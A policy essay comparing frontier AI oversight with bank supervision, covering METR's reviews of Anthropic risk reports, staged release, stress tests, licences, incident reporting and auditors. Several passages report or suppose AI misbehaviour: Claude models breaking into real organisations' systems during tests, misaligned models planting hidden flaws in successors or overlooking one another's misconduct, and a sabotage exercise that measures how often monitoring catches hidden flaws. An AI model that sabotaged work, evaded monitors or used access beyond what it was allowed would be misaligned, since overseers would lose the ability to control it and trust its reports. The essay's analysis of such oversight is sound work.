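METR has since found the kind of mistakes that a good validator looks for. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of model use, and its summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

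METR's October review is the best available example of effective challenge at a frontier developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the argument behind the new "low" rating. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but none of the data behind it, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

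Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve.

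Of the three conditions for effective challenge, METR came closest to meeting the one on skill. It had already run a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But its reviewers lack the tools of a bank's validators, who can check credit scores against later defaults. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

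METR was only partly independent. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR reported making only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

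METR had little standing, because its criticism could change a report but could not delay the use of a model. After METR (2026) reviewed a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version in March. METR's October review appeared 97 days after July 15, the last day the August report covered, and employees used the models throughout. A bank's validators, by contrast, normally finish before anyone uses the model.

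The terms have since improved. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

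METR published the first results in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR had seen far more than in October, but the public got less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

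Amodei has compared evaluators like these to the supervisors that regulators embed in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A closer parallel is an outside firm that a bank hires to validate a model. Such a firm can do useful work without legal powers if someone at the bank has to act on its findings. A developer could create that duty today by promising not to release a model, or expand its internal use, until a named executive has answered the reviewers' main objections in writing.

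### Model documentation and system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its test results, safeguards and known faults. In a risk report, like the one METR reviewed, a developer covers several models and argues that the overall danger is acceptable. Together, the two documents contain much of what a bank would put in a model's file.

A bank's file works because its readers can see everything. Validators can use it to challenge the model, engineers to repair it, and examiners to check their work. A system card is for the public, which includes competitors and criminals, so the developer has to leave things out. In a report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text: it could help people misuse the model, or it was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publication.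 Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team could read the full text, and Anthropic planned to ask the team and the outside reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

This check is sensible, but the episode over the pace of research shows its limits. The public learned that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but only the private readers learned how close Anthropic thought it was to doing so. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could join the argument, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A reasonable compromise would let a developer keep its calculation private but require it to publish the estimate and margin of error.

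### Limited use before validation is finished

American bank regulators sometimes let a bank use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use. This works if limited use is less dangerous than full use. Frontier developers do something similar when they release a model in stages, often to employees first, then to selected customers and finally to everyone.

Starting with employees is clearly safer if the danger is a stranger asking for help with a weapon, but it may be the most dangerous stage for misalignment. Anthropic argued in its August report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic employees relied heavily on Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Claude Mythos 5, to write software, generate training data and automate engineering tasks. A misaligned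 model doing that work could put hidden flaws in its successors. Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but Calvin complained that the framework the company wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on that use.

Testing a frontier model can itself do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Banks' rules on early use start when a model is put into use, because testing a credit score on old loans can't hurt anyone. A frontier developer's limits need to start before the first test, and the network has to enforce them, since the prompt may describe the model's environment wrongly. An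 untested model could begin with no passwords, no outside connections and no access to training code, and gain each permission as it passes the relevant tests.

### The three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt banks' three lines of defence. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this would expose risks nobody was covering and help directors oversee management.

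Developers already have the first line of defense and parts of the second. Anthropic's internal reviewers and Stress-Testing Team do second-line work. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. This resembles a bank whose validators can advise against using a model but can't block it. Many other frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

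Internal audit is the control that developers could copy most easily, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they need it. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor with no knowledge of biology could have found this gap by listing every way people access the models, sending a forbidden test question through each one, and checking which questions got through.

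Audit works in finance because auditors can inspect anything and report to the board. An AI developer could give its auditors the same rights. They could then establish whether the safeguards described in a risk report are actually running, though not whether a model is misaligned.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Catastrophes are too rare for outcomes analysis to show how likely they are. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent. If the yearly chance were only 1 in 1,000, it would be 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which risk the developer faces, even though one is ten times the other.

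Near misses are more common than disasters. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. This kind of search is a developer's closest equivalent to a bank's count of days with unexpectedly large losses. It can show how often models do something they shouldn't, but not how often that would lead to disaster.

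In that search, Claude looked for misconduct by Claude. The August report also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Banks build and use their own models too, but a credit-scoring model doesn't help design its successor or check its own validation. Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and a misaligned one might overlook misconduct on purpose. People should therefore check a random sample of what the model cleared, including transcripts the first scan never flagged.

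A frontier developer would also bear only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe such as a biological attack, and outsiders would bear most of it. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, yet banks still produced favourable estimates when these saved them capital. Amodei says that Anthropic has made commercially costly choices for safety, including strict biological safeguards, so developers do not simply ignore harm to others. But better internal controls would not change who bears the harm, and everyone who runs them works for the company.

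SR 11-7 called for yearly reviews. Anthropic reports on its risks every three to six months, but even that may be too slow. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. At twice the earlier rate, models would improve as much in the six months between reports as they used to in a year. Canada's bank regulator ties reviews to changes in the model as well as to the calendar. Developers could do the same by starting a new review whenever a model's test scores rise by a set amount or it gains a new kind of access.

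### Stress tests and margins for error

Financial supervisors also use stress tests to plan for events that are too rare to measure. They assume a disaster happens and estimate its effects, without needing to know how likely it is. The Federal Reserve describes a severe recession, with unemployment of around 10 percent, and estimates how much each large bank would lose. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 percent. If it would lose $25 billion in the recession, its ratio would fall to 7 percent, still above the basic minimum of 4.5 percent. The larger the fall, the more capital the bank must hold in normal times.

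A frontier developer could likewise assume that something has already gone wrong and measure what happens next.

| Assumed failure | Exercise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A model is sabotaging the company's software | Tell a model to hide flaws in copies of real programming tasks | Share of flaws that monitoring catches |
| A safety filter is off | Disable it on a copy of one system without warning the staff who monitor it | Days until somebody notices |
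| Tests understate the model's abilities | Assume that the model has already crossed the next threshold | Safeguards that aren't ready |
| Every agent has to stop | Cut off all agents' access during a drill | Minutes taken, and work that can't continue |

Suppose a model hides flaws in 200 tasks and monitoring catches 150, or 75 percent. How much the missed 25 percent matters depends on whether the company can undo the damage, a distinction Anthropic's report also draws. If a plot needs ten separate flaws and staff can repair everything after catching one, the chance that all ten escape is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. That estimate is too optimistic, because a monitor that misses one flaw will probably miss others like it. But if a single flaw can do permanent harm, the first attempt has a 25 percent chance of succeeding.

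Margins for error are simpler to borrow. Banks hold more capital than they expect to need because their estimates may be wrong. A developer that thinks doubling the speed of research would be dangerous could commit to act when research reaches 1.5 times its old pace. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 would have triggered action without any argument about whether to round it up to 2.

Sabotage exercises would have weaknesses that bank stress tests don't. A model told to sabotage may be less inventive than one that does so without being told to, and it may recognise the test. The Federal Reserve tests every large bank against the same hypothetical recession, whereas a developer that writes its own scenario can choose one it will pass. METR's pilot at four companies shows that one evaluator can examine the same risk at rival developers, but the companies took part voluntarily.

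A poor stress test result also needs to have a consequence. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital, which leaves less for dividends. The equivalent for a developer whose monitoring missed 50 of 200 flaws would be to stop using the model, until the monitoring improves, for any work where one flaw could do permanent harm.

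## Forms of outside supervision that frontier governance can borrow

A developer that promises to restrict a model after a poor stress test can later withdraw the promise, whereas a bank must make the corrections its supervisor orders. Some governments now impose binding duties on frontier developers, but most of these duties concern publishing plans and reporting incidents. Very few officials can inspect a developer the way an examiner inspects a bank.

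### The law as it stands

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

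New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. The state gave the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

A developer can largely comply with such laws by keeping its own promises. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this complaint and points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An auditor can confirm that a developer applied the threshold in its framework, but has no legal standard for calling that threshold too lenient.

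The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the severe risks those models create, so officials can ask whether the safeguards are good enough. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider. These powers let the Commission investigate a particular concern, but they don't place an official inside the company all year.

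### Regulating the company or the model

Bank supervisors examine a bank's models as part of supervising the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommended the same approach for AI, with frontier AI laws that cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

A law that covers the whole company reaches risks that a law based on training compute could miss. If a law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a developer that finds a more efficient method could train a leading model with 8 × 10^25 and fall outside it. The law might also miss dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as poor security around all of the company's models, or agents that automate its research.

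Deciding which companies to cover is difficult. A revenue test misses a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would include it, but might also include a large company whose AI only recommends films. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would prefer to define coverage by dangerous capabilities and have a federal office keep the definition up to date. It notes that the European Commission can already amend the EU's thresholds, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

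The two approaches can work together, as they do in banking. A bank's size largely determines how closely examiners watch it, and a model's risk determines how much testing the model gets. A frontier law could use spending to decide which companies officials examine, and capabilities to decide which safeguards each model needs.

### Examiners with standing access

Teams of examiners work year-round at the largest American banks. They can demand almost any record, and a bank can give them a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. The agencies keep what they learn confidential, which makes it easier for banks to be candid but also hides poor supervision from the public.

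In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision might be the best way to manage risk while still allowing innovation. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervisors as officials with the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. He acknowledges that supervisors sometimes face little oversight, but says they often supervise well. A LessWrong post, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on his work and finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though a nuclear accident looks more like an AI catastrophe.

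Continuous access matters because much of the risk arises before release. Suppose a developer decides on Monday to let an unreleased model edit its training code starting Thursday. An examiner who attends the Monday meeting can ask for the sabotage tests on Tuesday, while an auditor who comes once a year might read about the decision ten months later. METR's access to Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this kind of work, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

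Examiners who spend years inside a company may start to see its problems the way its managers do, or hope for a job there. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. In 2012 the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan missed the new model used to measure risk on the London Whale trades.

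Bank regulators rotate their examiners, and senior examiners who leave must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. In AI, there are perhaps five companies to examine, so someone barred from one could join another. A two-year ban covering all five would protect better, but it would deter many of the specialists the government needs. Sending a single team to test the same control at every developer might help more, because the team would depend less on any one company and could see whose control was weakest.

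### Licences

A company needs a charter before it can take deposits as a bank. The regulator assesses its capital, managers and business plan against criteria in a statute, and a rejected applicant can go to court. Supporters of AI licences want regulators to have a similar power to refuse permission in advance. A writer at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought frontier development would probably need some form of licensing, combined with liability and with rules to protect competition.

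*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how the United States improvised a form of AI licensing in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. By July 8 it had approval for a broad launch.

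The Trump administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such reviews in early August but had not published it by October 13, so developers had no public standard to meet (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the export controls the worst version of licensing because they were arbitrary and were imposed after customers had started using the models.

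Critics on both left and right fear political abuse. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model and denying it to the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that any choke point would become a political tool for a later administration. This objection is more serious for AI licences than for bank charters because a frontier model can affect what millions of people read.

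A law could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. It could also require licences only for steps that nobody can reverse. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can switch the model off, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), copies spread and nobody can recall them. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore much stronger for publishing weights.

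### Incident reports

Financial firms have less time to report an incident than AI developers do.

| Regime | What a firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | A computer incident that has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |
| DORA (EU financial firms) | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; an update 72 hours later; a final report a month after that |
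| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of confirming a reportable incident. An AI developer would have 72 hours in New York and, if there is no imminent danger to life, 15 days in California. By then, an agent that had copied itself to outside computers could be very hard to find.

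Developers can reasonably object that they can't explain a strange failure in a day, but banks don't have to either. The American rule requires only a short notice, by phone or email, and DORA spreads the explanation over more than a month. An AI law could likewise require a brief warning within 24 hours and an analysis within 15 days.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Claude models got into four real organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, they apparently hurt nobody and were not trying to deceive the company. Anthropic disclosed these cases, but read literally, SB 53 would not require a developer to report them. The bank rule also covers harm that is only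 likely. AI laws should do the same, and could require developers to report unauthorised access to an outside system whether or not anyone is hurt.

A June 2026 draft of a federal bill would send developers' reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A single office could notice when several developers report the same weakness, which separate state offices might miss.

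### Auditors the company does not choose

A listed company generally chooses and pays its own auditor. Since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors of American listed companies, but the auditor still has a reason to keep its client happy. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take the next deal to a more generous agency. Britain has a useful exception in that the FCA can order a review of a firm, choose the reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

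An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the choice of auditor matters. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors instead, paid from a central fund, with spot checks on their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment also changed how auditors were paid and checked, the results can't be attributed to random assignment alone.

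American proposals for AI mostly cover accreditation. The June draft would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations", require large developers to undergo an audit twice a year, and give the verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A View From DC*. In July, members of Congress introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and duties that vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Two California legislators are coordinating their bills on outside assessment, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

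*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. The government could prevent this by assigning certifiers at random and paying them a fixed fee from a fund that the developers finance.

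Proposals also differ on what happens when a verifier finds a dangerous model. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for such verifiers, compares three proposals. The June draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a deployment, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. The June draft's approach seems a sensible middle course, provided the court can act within days.

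The science may not yet support a verdict that a model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Audits of controls are more dependable. For example, an auditor can establish that a biological filter was off for eleven months, even if nobody can say how much danger this created. Lawmakers should start with audits of controls and not call the result a safety certificate.

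### An industry-run regulator

FINRA is a private body that American brokers must join and pay for. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes violations, while the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. In 2026, Google, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the idea of a similar body for AI, according to Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering one. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but the work then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

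The White House settled for a weaker, voluntary accord, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This closely resembles a bank's three lines of defence with an auditor added, but no supervisor can enforce it. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

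In April, Thomas proposed a body for AI modeled on FINRA. He expects it to write rules faster than a government agency would and to pay engineers the $1 million a year that he thinks they cost. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and could write rules itself if the body did nothing. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the body's board by two or three seats (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry).

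Financial history gives reasons to doubt industry self-regulation. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. Two academics had exposed the pattern from public price data. Frontier developers' most important data are confidential, so outsiders would be less likely to find a similar problem. Steele (2026) draws on this kind of experience in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

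Thomas answers that developers want their rivals to face scrutiny. That is true of rules that hurt one company more than another, but all developers might prefer a loose rule on, for example, how much an unreleased model may do inside the company. His plan also requires each independent board member to win majority support from the industry members. He wants people whom the industry respects, but the requirement would let developers block any candidate they expected to be tough. Letting developers comment on candidates without voting would be safer.

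### Capital and insurance

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, which also gives their owners a reason to avoid those losses. That incentive could matter for AI, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $40 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. Expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer would bear only $40 million of it. Spending $100 million a year to halve the risk would save society $250 million and the developer only $20 million, so its shareholders would lose money on a worthwhile precaution.

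The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed stronger liability for AI companies, with compulsory insurance so that they could pay for more of the damage. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where each American reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety.

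However, no insurer knows what to charge for an AI catastrophe. If the annual chance of the $500 billion disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected annual loss is between $50 million and $5 billion. A developer whose own tests determined its premium would also have an incentive to understate the risk, like the German banks that underestimated defaults. And $16 billion would cover only about 3 percent of the damage.

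Insurance is more promising for smaller, more frequent harms, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. Insurers already sell cover against cyberattacks and can learn from claims. They could, for example, charge developers less if they isolate their tests from the internet. Governments would still need other ways to prevent a catastrophe.

### Staff, costs and small companies

Skilled people are scarce whichever model governments choose. The June draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). At Thomas's price of $1 million a year per engineer, that would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers or other staff. He proposes a levy on providers of computing power. If they took in $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million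 a year without annual funding from Congress.

Not every examiner needs to be a machine learning expert. Bank examiners and auditors already have the skills to check who can switch off a filter, or whether an executive answered a reviewer's objections. The scarce specialists could then concentrate on judging tests of a model's abilities and intentions.

Fixed costs are hardest for small companies to bear. If audits and examinations cost $4 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, but one with $20 million would spend 20 percent. Large developers might therefore welcome strict rules that discourage competitors. Size thresholds, as in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. They also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model, so a law should let officials designate such a company individually.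 Thomas thinks membership would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and wants start-ups that train one to join so that large companies don't write the rules alone.

### What can start without a new law

A mandatory American licence would need a new law or an existing statutory power, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted when Trump issued the June order. CAISI signed voluntary agreements in May to test several developers' models before release, according to EY, and Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed such testing since 2024.

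| Measure | What can start now | What needs a new law in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | CAISI can ask for access to models before developers use them internally | Compulsory access all year |
| Licences | CAISI can test models before release by agreement | Power to refuse a release, with criteria and appeals |
| Incident reports | State reporting under SB 53, and from January the RAISE Act; developers can tell CAISI about near misses | A national duty that covers near misses |
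| Auditors | Developers can let an outside body pick their auditor | Compulsory audits beyond Illinois, with auditors the state assigns |
| Industry regulator | A voluntary body, which Thomas says the president could sponsor under the Defense Production Act | Compulsory membership and binding rules |
| Insurance | Government buyers can require it in contracts | A requirement for every large developer |

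Under existing law, the European Commission can appoint independent experts, not chosen by the developer, to evaluate a model. It would need a new law to station examiners at a developer permanently.

American financial regulation is moving towards non-binding guidance, so a government that copied it in late 2026 would get a weaker system than the one that supervised banks a few years ago. Since November, bank examiners have generally needed a legal violation or foreseeable financial harm before they can require a correction. A frontier examiner under a similar rule could rarely act, because hardly anyone can show that a particular flaw will probably lead to a catastrophe. A law for frontier developers should instead follow the SEC's market access rule and let examiners order a correction whenever a required safeguard is missing or doesn't work.

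The June draft could also leave less supervision than there is now, because it would override state laws for three years. If it replaced the duties in California, New York and Illinois before CAISI had licensed enough auditors, developers could spend part of that time with no mandatory outside check. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.
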